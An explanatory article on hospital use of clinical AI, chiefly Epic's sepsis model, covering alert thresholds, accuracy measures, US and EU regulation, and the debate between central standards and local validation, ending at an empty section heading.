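# Central guidelines and local adaptation when hospitals deploy AI

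## What is decided nationally and what is decided in the hospital

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient. It ranges from simple warnings that two drugs interact to artificial intelligence (AI) models that estimate which patients are about to become seriously ill. Most hospitals buy this software, often from the company that supplies their electronic record system. Its medical knowledge usually comes from clinical guidelines, which are recommendations that national or professional bodies issue after systematically reviewing the evidence. A hospital that adopts an outside tool has to decide how much to change it to fit its own patients, staff and protocols. These changes are called local adaptation, and hospital researchers disagree about how much of it is wise.

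About half of US hospitals use Epic Systems' record system, which comes with a sepsis model. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection, and doctors need to catch it early. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the data in each patient's record to calculate a score between 0 and 100. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that each health system chooses the score at which an alert appears. Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation, and health systems settle on their own figure after testing the model locally.

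Somebody must also choose who gets the alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes two county emergency departments that showed an earlier version of the alert to physicians, at the threshold the vendor recommended. In a trial cited in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the software flagged the record and also notified the emergency department's pharmacist. Patients received antimicrobials after 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours in the comparison group. The recipient then needs to know what to do. A nurse might check the patient before anyone calls a doctor, or the alert might summon a team to the bedside. Some hospitals keep a dedicated sepsis team for this, while others send their general rapid response team or gather the staff already caring for the patient.

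*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals between them were running the newer version of this model in August 2025. All of them had to answer these questions about the same software.

### From the guideline to the bedside

The chain of decisions starts with a professional body, which for sepsis is the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, funded by the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) and its European counterpart. A panel of 69 people from 23 countries wrote the 2026 edition of its guideline for adults, and each recommendation needed the agreement of at least 80% of the voting panelists. In SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, the panel recommends that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients and have standard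 procedures for treating sepsis, though programmes may vary by setting. The panel gives limited guidance on the choice of tool, advising hospitals that rely on a single screening tool to prefer one of four simple scores, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), to another simple score called qSOFA.

The panel endorses no AI model for screening, and Prescott and colleagues leave that to future comparative research. In *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*, three panel members, Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026), expect that AI tools may enter guidelines as aids to clinical judgement once prospective studies have validated them. So a hospital that displays Epic's score has an international recommendation to screen, but none on whether this score is a good way to do it.

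Panels also state how strong each recommendation is. A strong recommendation is one that most or all patients should receive, and managers can reasonably turn it into a performance measure. A conditional recommendation depends more on the patient's values, the circumstances and the available resources. Prescott and colleagues consider conditional recommendations less suitable for rigid enforcement and write that "flexibility and local context should guide their adaptation into policy." Many of the guideline's 129 statements are conditional, so the guideline itself calls for some local adaptation. National bodies may also adapt international guidelines. *The evolution of sepsis care* notes that Germany's 2025 guideline, adapted from the 2021 international one, also leaves the choice of screening tool open.

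Governments regulate both the hospital and the software. US hospitals report on their early sepsis treatment under a federal measure called SEP-1, and New York State has its own sepsis regulations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, but a 2016 law excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on that exclusion. Sepsis alerts are a borderline case. CITI Program, a training provider, lists them among the time-critical alarms that the FDA treats as devices, but National Law Review notes that the agency has deleted most of the wording that automatically made time-critical software a device. Another federal office, ONC, certifies record systems, and its *HTI-5 Final Rule* has reduced the requirements vendors must meet for certification. Epic lets its customers set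 the alert threshold, whether or not the alert counts as a device.

The hospital then sets its own protocol, usually through a committee. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) says in *Hospital Sepsis Program Core Elements* that there is no single template for a sepsis programme. It wants hospital guidelines to follow the published ones while taking account of local resources, patients and patterns of disease. In its example, international guidelines call for prompt antimicrobials, and the hospital's guideline names the drug because resistance and pharmacy stock vary from place to place. The hospital also picks the screening tool, and CDC asks it to keep false alarms down. Some hospitals have nurses screen at the bedside, with or without software, a practice that *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* describes as widespread.

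Not every hospital has a committee to do this. CDC's *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices* (2024), a survey of 5,254 US hospitals about their practices in 2023, found that 78% had a sepsis committee, compared with 59% of those with 25 beds or fewer, and that 71% had a written hospital guideline or care pathway. A "local" decision may also cover several hospitals. The 731 hospitals with Epic's newer model belong to 95 organisations, an average of nearly eight each, so a committee in one city may well be choosing for a ward in another.

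The vendor has also made decisions that no committee reviews. Epic chose the model's input data and the definition of sepsis that the model learned to predict. It also advises customers to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is back yet. How well the tool works therefore depends partly on the speed of the hospital's laboratory, which a buyer could easily miss.

The final decision usually belongs to the clinician who sees the alert. Most alerts can be overridden, which means proceeding without following the alert, whether it was right or wrong. A hard stop blocks the action, either entirely or until a third party approves it, so a committee that installs one takes the decision away from the clinician. For sepsis, the guideline panel leans towards the clinician, and SCCM lists as good practice that sepsis is a clinical diagnosis, which no single test should rule in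 or out.

### Three kinds of tool

How much a hospital can change depends on the sort of software it has bought. The oldest sort is the fixed rule, which triggers an alert when the record meets conditions that a person has written. Drug-allergy warnings work this way, as does qSOFA, which counts three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) and treats two or more as a positive screen. A hospital can usually change almost anything about such an alert, including its conditions, wording and recipient, and whether it interrupts or blocks, and can also switch it off. Because anyone can read the rule, a committee can debate it line by line.

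An algorithm builds a machine-learning risk score by finding the combination of data in past records that best predicted the outcome, so nobody writes the conditions. Epic's newer sepsis model combines 66 features through a large set of decision trees, and no clinician could work out its score by hand. The vendor controls the underlying design, but the hospital can set the threshold, choose who receives alerts and mute repeat alerts for some hours. With this model, the hospital can also have the weights refitted to its own past patients, as all four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues did before they switched it on.

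A few hospitals build both the model and the process for using it. Duke University Hospital made every choice and did all the work locally for Sepsis Watch, a model it trained on 42,000 inpatient encounters. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the steps from score to treatment while the model was still in development.

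Language models are the newest sort. They are a form of generative AI, which creates new text, images or audio, whereas predictive AI estimates how likely an outcome is (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). In a hospital, a language model may draft a consultation note from a recording, summarise a long chart or suggest a diagnosis. It has no single numerical setting to adjust, but the hospital can change the prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives), the documents it may draw on, the tasks for which staff may use it and the person who must check the output. The supplier usually keeps control of the model itself and may replace it with a newer version. Two hospitals with the same licence can end up with rather different tools because of a page of instructions, and neither has an obvious figure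 with which to report what it changed.

### What the measures mean

Arguments about adaptation rely on a few statistics, all of which the Epic model can illustrate. Tuttle and colleagues tested it on 31,951 hospital stays at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. Clinicians did not see the model's scores during the test. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of the stays, or 3.3%.

The threshold is the score at which a model triggers an alert, here 25. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, which was 650 of the 1,049, or 62%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged. At Tufts it was 87.6%, and the remaining 12.4% of some 30,900 stays without sepsis produced about 3,800 false alarms. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It was 14.5% (650 of roughly 4,480 alerts), or about six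 false alerts for every true one.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is as well as on the tool. If sepsis were twice as common at another hospital and the model had the same sensitivity and specificity there, about 26% of its alerts would be correct by the same arithmetic, and clinicians there might think much better of the software.

A lower alert threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Too many false alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond appropriately less often because alerts are too frequent or too often irrelevant. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department whose clinicians had already stopped paying attention to a rule-based sepsis alert. When the department introduced a statistical model instead, it chose a threshold that would limit false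 alarms, accepting a sensitivity of 76% rather than the 80% it had aimed for. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review, adds that the right threshold also depends on how many staff and intensive care beds a hospital has. If so, a vendor cannot determine the right threshold from the model alone.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so it does not depend on any one threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The result depends on what the analyst counts. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 when they used the peak score from each stay, but only 0.62 when they judged each prediction separately.

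Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates that actually occur. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred patients a 10% risk, about ten of them will go on to have the condition. AUROC does not measure calibration, since a model can rank patients in the right order and still greatly overestimate every risk. Epic's score is not presented as a probability, so a clinician who takes a score of 25 to mean a 25% chance of sepsis will be misled, even if the score ranks patients well.

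### How much AI hospitals use, and where it comes from

The best national figures for the United States come from Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They analysed survey responses collected from 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025, weighted to represent the country's nonfederal acute care hospitals. Of these hospitals, 81% used AI and 77% used generative AI. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded consultations, at 73%, while 70% used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients and 54% used it for clinical decision support.

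The table shows the share of hospitals that use each kind of AI and, among those hospitals, the share that got tools from each source. Many hospitals named more than one source.

| Kind of AI | Hospitals using it | From the record-system vendor | From a third party | Self-developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 69% | 74% | 68% | 55% |
| Generative | 77% | 61% | 85% | 29% |
| Either | 81% | 75% | 88% | 51% |

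Richwine and colleagues think that "self-developed" in the last column most likely refers to changes to commercial models, such as new prompts. That would make it a form of local adaptation, so the column should not be read as showing that half of these hospitals wrote their own AI. Among hospitals that use predictive AI, those in a multi-hospital system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to report self-developed models, after adjustment for size and other characteristics.

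Hospitals' use of generative AI has grown quickly, though less steeply than a first comparison suggests. Everson and colleagues put it at 31.5% of hospitals in 2024, but they counted only tools that hospitals had built into the record system. Counted the same way, the 2025 figure is 61%. In both surveys, one knowledgeable person answered for each hospital, and a hospital with a single tool in a single department counted as a user. The surveys measure how many hospitals face the choice between using a tool as supplied and adapting it, but not how often clinicians act on its advice.

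### Where the views part

People draw different conclusions from this chain, and much of their disagreement is about facts. Some want national bodies to set the standard and hospitals to follow it. Others want each hospital to test what it receives and change it where it fits badly. A third group takes a middle position, in which certain limits apply everywhere and hospitals choose freely within them.

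It is disputed whether a guideline that a hospital or region has adapted leads to better care than the original, or whether local staff merely like it more. It is also disputed whether prediction models transfer between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied would each have needed a different threshold, ranging from 14 to 37, and it is not clear whether that calls for a better central model or for local tuning.

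Overrides are even harder to interpret, because a count alone doesn't show why clinicians dismissed the alerts. A clinician who dismisses a sepsis alert may have examined the patient and found no sepsis, or may have stopped reading alerts weeks ago. People will want to give clinicians more discretion if they attribute overrides to good judgement, and to add more hard stops if they attribute them to inattention.

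Testing a model on local patients takes data, analysts and time, and so does repeating the test when the patients or the software change. Duke could build a sepsis model from scratch, but the case for local choice depends a good deal on whether a 25-bed hospital with no sepsis committee can do even a small part of that work.

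## The case for central standards

One argument for central standards is that a small hospital has too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Suppose that 25-bed hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 33 of them develop sepsis, the same rate as at Tufts. If it tested Epic's model for a full year and found a sensitivity of 62%, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) would run from about 45% to 79%. The hospital could not tell whether the model catches half its sepsis patients or three-quarters of them. Tufts had 1,049 cases, which narrows the range to between 59% and 65%. A national body with results from hundreds of hospitals could also check whether the model works as well on surgical wards as on medical ones.

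Rare harms are harder still to find locally. Suppose one alert in 10,000 leads to a serious injury, such as a bad reaction to an antibiotic in a patient who has no infection. A hospital group with as many alerts as Tufts, about 4,480, would have only a 36% chance of seeing such an injury, and its staff would probably put it down to bad luck. If all 731 hospitals with the newer model had as many alerts as the average Tufts hospital, there would be around 110 injuries, and anyone who collected the reports in one place might well notice a pattern. A central body can also spread a mistake to all 731 hospitals at once, though it can then correct the mistake at all of them.

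Another argument for central standards is that they can reduce what health researchers call unwarranted variation, meaning differences in care that neither the patients' conditions nor their wishes explain. For example, one hospital might set its sepsis alert threshold at 20 because its committee fears missing a case, while another across town chooses 35 because its nurses complained about false alarms. A patient with a score of 28 would then trigger an alert at the first hospital but not at the second. Supporters of central standards regard that as a defect in care. They can accept that hospitals differ, but they think a hospital should have to show that its patients or resources are different before it departs from the standard.

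A common standard also lets outsiders compare hospitals. A hospital with few sepsis alerts may be treating infections early, or it may have set a high threshold, and outsiders can't tell which if every hospital uses its own settings and definition of sepsis. Hospitals would also have to agree on how to count, as the two very different AUROCs from Tufts show.

The quality of pooled evidence depends on the range of hospitals that contribute to it. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, cites a 2020 paper that found that most of the data used to train deep-learning systems in medicine came from California, New York or Massachusetts. Many states contributed no data. A central body could collect data more widely, but until it does, a rural hospital has some reason to doubt that the national average describes its own patients.

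### Which software the FDA regulates

In the United States, the FDA is the main central check on clinical software, but its authority extends only to medical devices. The 2016 law that exempts some decision-support software, the 21st Century Cures Act, sets four criteria, which CITI Program outlines and two law firms discuss in more detail, Cooley in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026):

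- The software does not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as the patient's record or trusted clinical references.
- It supports a health care professional's decision about care and does not drive that decision.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

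A qSOFA alert seems to qualify, because a nurse can count the three signs without help. Software that looks for tumours on a scan does not, because it analyses an image, and software that advises patients directly is generally a device too. Epic's sepsis model is harder to classify, because clinicians cannot retrace its scores and it is debatable how much on-screen explanation would make up for that. The last criterion is sensible because it is meant to bring in the FDA where clinicians are least able to check the advice themselves.

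The 2026 guidance puts less software under FDA oversight than the 2022 version did. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will ease enforcement of the device requirements for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Such software may still legally be a device, but its maker can expect the agency not to enforce those requirements. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had accused the FDA of adding conditions that are arguably not in the statute.

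The FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The next day the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices (Sheppard Mullin, *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, 2026). Stronger central control of hospital AI would therefore go against the FDA's recent direction.

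Tools that hospitals build for themselves are another gap. Gary Weissman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI that most academic centres believe FDA oversight covers only firms that market across state lines, and so excludes the centres' own systems.

### What clearance leaves untested

The FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices by December 2025, according to AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers. A company usually obtains clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, meaning about as safe and effective for the same use. For an AI tool, the evidence often consists of its accuracy on stored cases for which experts already know the answer. Requiring this evidence is useful because it stops companies from selling devices on marketing claims alone. But the company does not usually have to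 show that patients recover faster where doctors use the tool, or that a ward has enough nurses to answer its alerts.

When the American Heart Association (2025) published advice for health systems on evaluating AI, it said that only a fraction of cleared tools undergo rigorous evaluation for clinical impact, fairness or bias. It added that FDA review covers only a small portion of the AI tools in health care.

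The main objection to relying on FDA clearance is that the FDA evaluates a product, while much of the harm or benefit depends on how a hospital uses it. The same sepsis score may go to a pharmacist who has the antibiotic ready within minutes, or to a screen that nobody watches at night. Daniel Herman, a pathologist who runs a hospital laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, "We need to focus on the bedside," and pointed out that the FDA does not oversee what happens there.

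Herman, Weissman and their colleague Jenna Reece still want a federal body to set the rules. They propose a system modelled on the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' rules for clinical laboratories. Each laboratory has a director who is responsible for its work, staff verify that every test performs properly on site, and outside reviewers inspect the results. The requirements grow with the complexity of the test and the risk to the patient, so a cancer screening test needs far more supervision than a pregnancy test. They accept that clearance is not enough, so they want a national requirement for hospitals to check AI tools locally. They say they have not settled how to fund the checks, and they expect record-system vendors to resist.

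### Monitoring after release

Supporters of central control usually answer that products should still be monitored once hospitals are using them. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to detect and correct changes in the performance of AI devices in everyday use, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA seeks feedback on measuring AI-enabled medical device performance* (2025). The agency can also approve certain changes to a model in advance, so that a manufacturer can correct a problem without a new application.

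Hospitals supported monitoring but wanted others to do it. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, found that hospitals and medical groups called it the manufacturers' responsibility and warned that many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate or monitor AI. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association asked, on behalf of nearly 5,000 member organisations, for monitoring standards for vendors that reflect each device's risk. According to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*, the association wanted the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and fit any new requirements into existing rules. It did not want new monitoring duties for software exempt from the device rules.

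Some manufacturers preferred to keep their existing controls. Olympus asked the FDA to rely on existing quality management systems. Mark Leahey, the head of a manufacturers' association, conceded that models that keep learning from new data on their own might need special monitoring, MedTech Dive reports.

Manufacturers are well placed to notice rare failures because they see reports from every customer. A manufacturer may also see that its model has started to give higher scores at one hospital, but only the hospital knows whether those patients had sepsis and how staff responded. Central monitoring therefore needs a steady supply of local records, which someone at the 25-bed hospital has to send.

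Monitoring of devices also does not cover exempt software. The Cures Act requires the FDA to report on the risks and benefits of such software, and in August 2026 the hospital association sent its views for that report in a letter, *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input*. In it, the association says it appreciates the agency's updates to its account of which software counts as a device.

### Disclosure by record-system vendors

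ONC has also exercised central control over decision support inside certified record systems by requiring disclosure. Since January 2025, its HTI-1 rule has required vendors to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including the data used to train the model, the uses for which it is unsuitable and the results of any outside tests. The rule applied whether or not the FDA regarded the tool as a device. It set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor with a mediocre model could comply by disclosing how it performed.

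ONC proposed to drop these "model cards" in December 2025, in the rulemaking that led to the HTI-5 Final Rule. A large health system can ask for the same facts when it negotiates a contract. A small hospital has much less bargaining power and is also least able to learn those facts by testing the tool itself.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union law gives hospitals duties of their own. Most AI software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an outside body's approval as a medical device, which makes it "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act of 2024. A hospital that uses such a system is a "deployer" and must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained and competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data it controls are suitable. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

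The Act also discourages some kinds of local adaptation. A hospital that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider, including the duty to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's purpose. Choosing a threshold from a range that the manufacturer tested should not count as substantial, but retraining the model on data from the hospital's own patients might, unless the manufacturer had planned for it.

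Hospitals have some time to prepare. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices and other regulated products to 2 August 2028. The EU's existing rules on medical devices apply in the meantime. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats AI with a medical purpose as a medical device, under regulations from 2002. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report problems. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in health care.

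### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

Language models are hard to regulate under a system that depends on testing a finished product. The FDA can regulate generative AI that meets the definition of a medical device, but developers have mostly avoided meeting it. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The most common use of AI in US hospitals is drafting notes from recorded consultations, which is largely administrative work.

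In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. Regulators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's concern that generative AI may have too wide a range of inputs and outputs for this to be practical. A doctor can phrase a question to a language model in many ways, and the model may give different answers to the same question.

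The FDA's alternative borrows from how physicians train. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a "competency assessment" in which a device would first be tested on benchmarks away from patients and then have to confirm its performance in clinical use. The agency would expect more evidence the more independently a device acts and the more its output matters to the patient's care. A tool that orders antibiotics by itself would rank much higher on both counts than one that suggests wording for a discharge letter.

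After releasing a product, a manufacturer might have to monitor both the product and the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which it is built. Another company often owns the foundation model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a voluntary scheme that would let foundation model owners give it information in confidence. A device maker could refer to this information in its application but would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

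The FDA states that its paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out these ideas. The paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the approach to risk but insisted that the term "device" not be extended to software that the law exempts. The Coalition for Health AI urged the FDA to keep its rigorous review before release and to strengthen surveillance afterwards, according to Targeted News Service.

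The American Hospital Association sent the FDA its recommendations on regulatory frameworks for generative AI medical devices on the last day (*AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). Three days later, Vaidya reported that provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance (*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). The groups argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices.

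That argument favours central testing, but hospitals that make it may have to give up some freedom to adapt their tools. If a hospital rewrites a language model's prompt, the developer's tests may no longer apply to the version it uses. A developer held responsible for the tool's results therefore has good reason to lock settings like the prompt.

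## The case for local validation and adaptation

Supporters of local validation think that a tool's test results often will not hold at the next hospital. A developer who locks the tool's settings to protect those results assumes that they will. The case for local validation took its present form in 2023, when Youssef, Pencina and colleagues criticised external validation, the usual test of a clinical model, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*. In this test, researchers run a finished model on data from somewhere other than the place that trained it. Youssef and colleagues point out that researchers rarely carry out the studies that should follow, which test whether the model helps patients, so a good result on one or two outside datasets is treated as final proof. Researchers also tend to choose datasets because they are available, whether or not they resemble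 data from the hospitals that will buy the model.

Youssef and colleagues' deeper objection is that many models use information about how a hospital runs as well as biological measurements. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible. They add that an outside dataset cannot show what staff will do with the model's output. They want every hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and to repeat the test at intervals, as engineers routinely do with machine-learning systems in other industries. After criticism of its sepsis model, Epic said it would tune the model to each hospital's patients, which Youssef and colleagues regard as tacit acceptance of their position.

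### How hospitals differ

The problem is as old as the field. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere, as Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, recount. Several differences between hospitals can cause such a failure:

- Patient mix affects how common a disease is and which form it takes. A change in how common it is mainly upsets calibration, which analysts can correct fairly easily in simple models.
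- Clinicians order tests at different rates. They usually order a test because they suspect something, so a model can learn to treat the order itself as a sign of illness. That sign is useless in a hospital that runs the test on everyone.
- Hospitals code the same thing differently. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* reports that six sites each used a different set of codes for injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic. The model seemed to recognise the drug only when it met the training site's codes.
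- Equipment varies, and a powerful model can learn what it usually means when a particular machine took the X-ray.
- Staffing and routines vary too. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* describes a model for predicting stays of more than four days that lost accuracy on patients from elsewhere. Discharge criteria, chest-tube practice and bed management may all change what a four-day stay means.
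- Any of these can change over time within one hospital. The COVID-19 pandemic affected Epic's sepsis model so much that at least one large academic hospital switched it off, according to Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*.

Lasko and colleagues doubt that it would work well for a central developer to remove every pattern that varies between sites, because those patterns help with prediction. Radiologists, too, want to know who ordered a scan and why. A model without such information would probably transfer better between sites but be less accurate. Correcting for patient mix alone may not help much either. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, models generally did worse at other hospitals, and that correction made little difference.

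Lasko and colleagues concede that some failures come from avoidable development mistakes, such as fitting a model so closely to one dataset that it picks up chance patterns. They know of no experiment that measures how much these mistakes contribute compared with real differences between hospitals. Better central testing could prevent the mistakes, so the case for local validation is strongest if the real differences cause more of the failures.

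### Recurring local validation, step by step

The hospital first runs the model on records of past patients whose outcomes it knows. This test can expose mismatched codes, scores that run too high and groups of patients for whom the model works badly. However, past records contain information that nobody had at the time. If the data include antibiotics that a doctor had already started for suspected sepsis, the model can "predict" sepsis from the treatment. A test on old records also cannot show whether live data will reach the model promptly and in the right form.

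The next step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its output. In Toronto, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022, *The silent trial*) ran one for their model, which reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and estimates which have an obstruction that will need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original dataset. In the silent trial, between August and December 2020, it fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model classed all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

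The new patients were younger, and their obstructions were more often on the right, so the team added age and side to the model. The AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format, which was JPEG in the original dataset and PNG in the trial. A test on the original files would not have revealed this problem. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the image-only model reached 0.84 without training on the new patients. The team then retrained it on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, in which it reached 0.92 but still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys.

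A silent trial cannot show whether clinicians would act on an alert, ignore it or trust it too much. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) adds that hospitals need a separate comparative study to find out whether patients benefit. Running the model silently for some clinicians can provide the comparison group for such a study. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, showed a language model's alerts to some clinicians and ran the model silently for others. This let Penda compare visits in which an alert appeared with visits in which one would have appeared.

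Next, the hospital chooses the alert threshold. The silent trial shows how many cases the model would have caught, and how many alerts staff would have received, at each possible threshold. A threshold chosen elsewhere can work badly. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* moved models that predict death in intensive care between two sets of patient records without changing the threshold. One model caught 44 of 117 deaths and raised 422 false alarms. Another, moved in the opposite direction, caught two of 33. A new threshold can help if a model ranks patients well but gives scores that are too high or too low. These models also ranked patients poorly, which a new threshold can't correct.

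The hospital may also decide at this point not to use the model. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends explicit go/no-go limits. It makes sense to set them before anyone sees the results, when people are less tempted to excuse poor ones.

Once the model is in use, the hospital monitors it against set limits. Hellmeier and colleagues suggest three triggers for re-evaluating the model: a scheduled date, an event such as a safety incident or a change of equipment, and an automatic warning that the model's inputs or outputs have shifted. This monitoring can catch a sudden jump in alerts after the laboratory changes a test.

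Accuracy is harder to judge once clinicians act on the alerts. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent organ failure, the records will show a false alarm, so a useful model may appear to be getting worse. There is also little evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review based on a search of four databases, included only 18 studies of clinical AI after development, few of which monitored a tool in live use.

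When a model falls outside its limits, the hospital can have it retrained or withdraw it. Youssef and colleagues think that even a small amount of local data can help tune a model, and the kidney-injury study found that models refitted to local data were generally more accurate. But Hellmeier and colleagues note that a hospital usually cannot retrain a commercial device without the manufacturer. They also warn that the newest records reflect the old model's influence on care, and that nobody yet knows how much harm retraining on them does. A retrained model is in effect a new one, so the hospital has to test it again.

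### From a proposal to a standard

Hellmeier and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for device makers, in which local tuning follows regulatory approval. All of them work for or own shares in such a company, and three have applied for a patent on parts of the method. The idea then appeared in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance advises hospitals to validate their AI tools regularly and to ask vendors, before buying, whether they will tune or test a tool on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. The Joint Commission now offers voluntary certification based on this work, but according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, the certification covers how an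 organisation manages AI and does not validate individual products.

Silent trials have spread without agreed rules. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running them in pathology, cites a review that found 75 in 16 countries. Adelaide University researchers led a review of such trials, and the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that some measured things of no clinical use. Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project to write guidance for silent trials, wants the trials to be mandatory.

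Few of those who took up local validation want to abolish external validation, as the title of Youssef and colleagues' paper proposes. *From bedside to bench* still treats it as essential for any tool used outside the place that developed it, while agreeing that no tool is ever "fully validated". This seems the more sensible position, because an outside test can eliminate a bad model before hundreds of hospitals spend time on it, and a local test can then show whether a promising one works on a particular ward.

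Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, extend the argument to language models, which developers often test on medical exam questions. They propose five principles for evaluating AI in health care:

- Local: evaluators test the tool in the setting and on the patients for which the hospital intends it.
- Task-specific: they test the job that staff will give it. Of 519 studies of language models in health care, only 5% used real patient data.
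- Agile: they keep testing. One study followed four models for two and a half years and found a gradual decline, most noticeable at one year.
- Reflective: they state the values behind their choice of measures and thresholds, since a hospital that prizes efficiency may count as success something that patients do not.
- Community-partnered: patients and others whom the tool affects share in the decisions, including whether to use it at all.

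Bielick and colleagues give the example of one radiology tool used at two hospitals. An academic centre might use it as a second reader for specialists and test it on complex cases. A community hospital might rely on it to support general radiologists with no specialist at hand, and would need to test it on images from portable or lower-quality machines. A level of accuracy that is acceptable at the academic centre could be dangerous at the community hospital.

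### What a small sample can show

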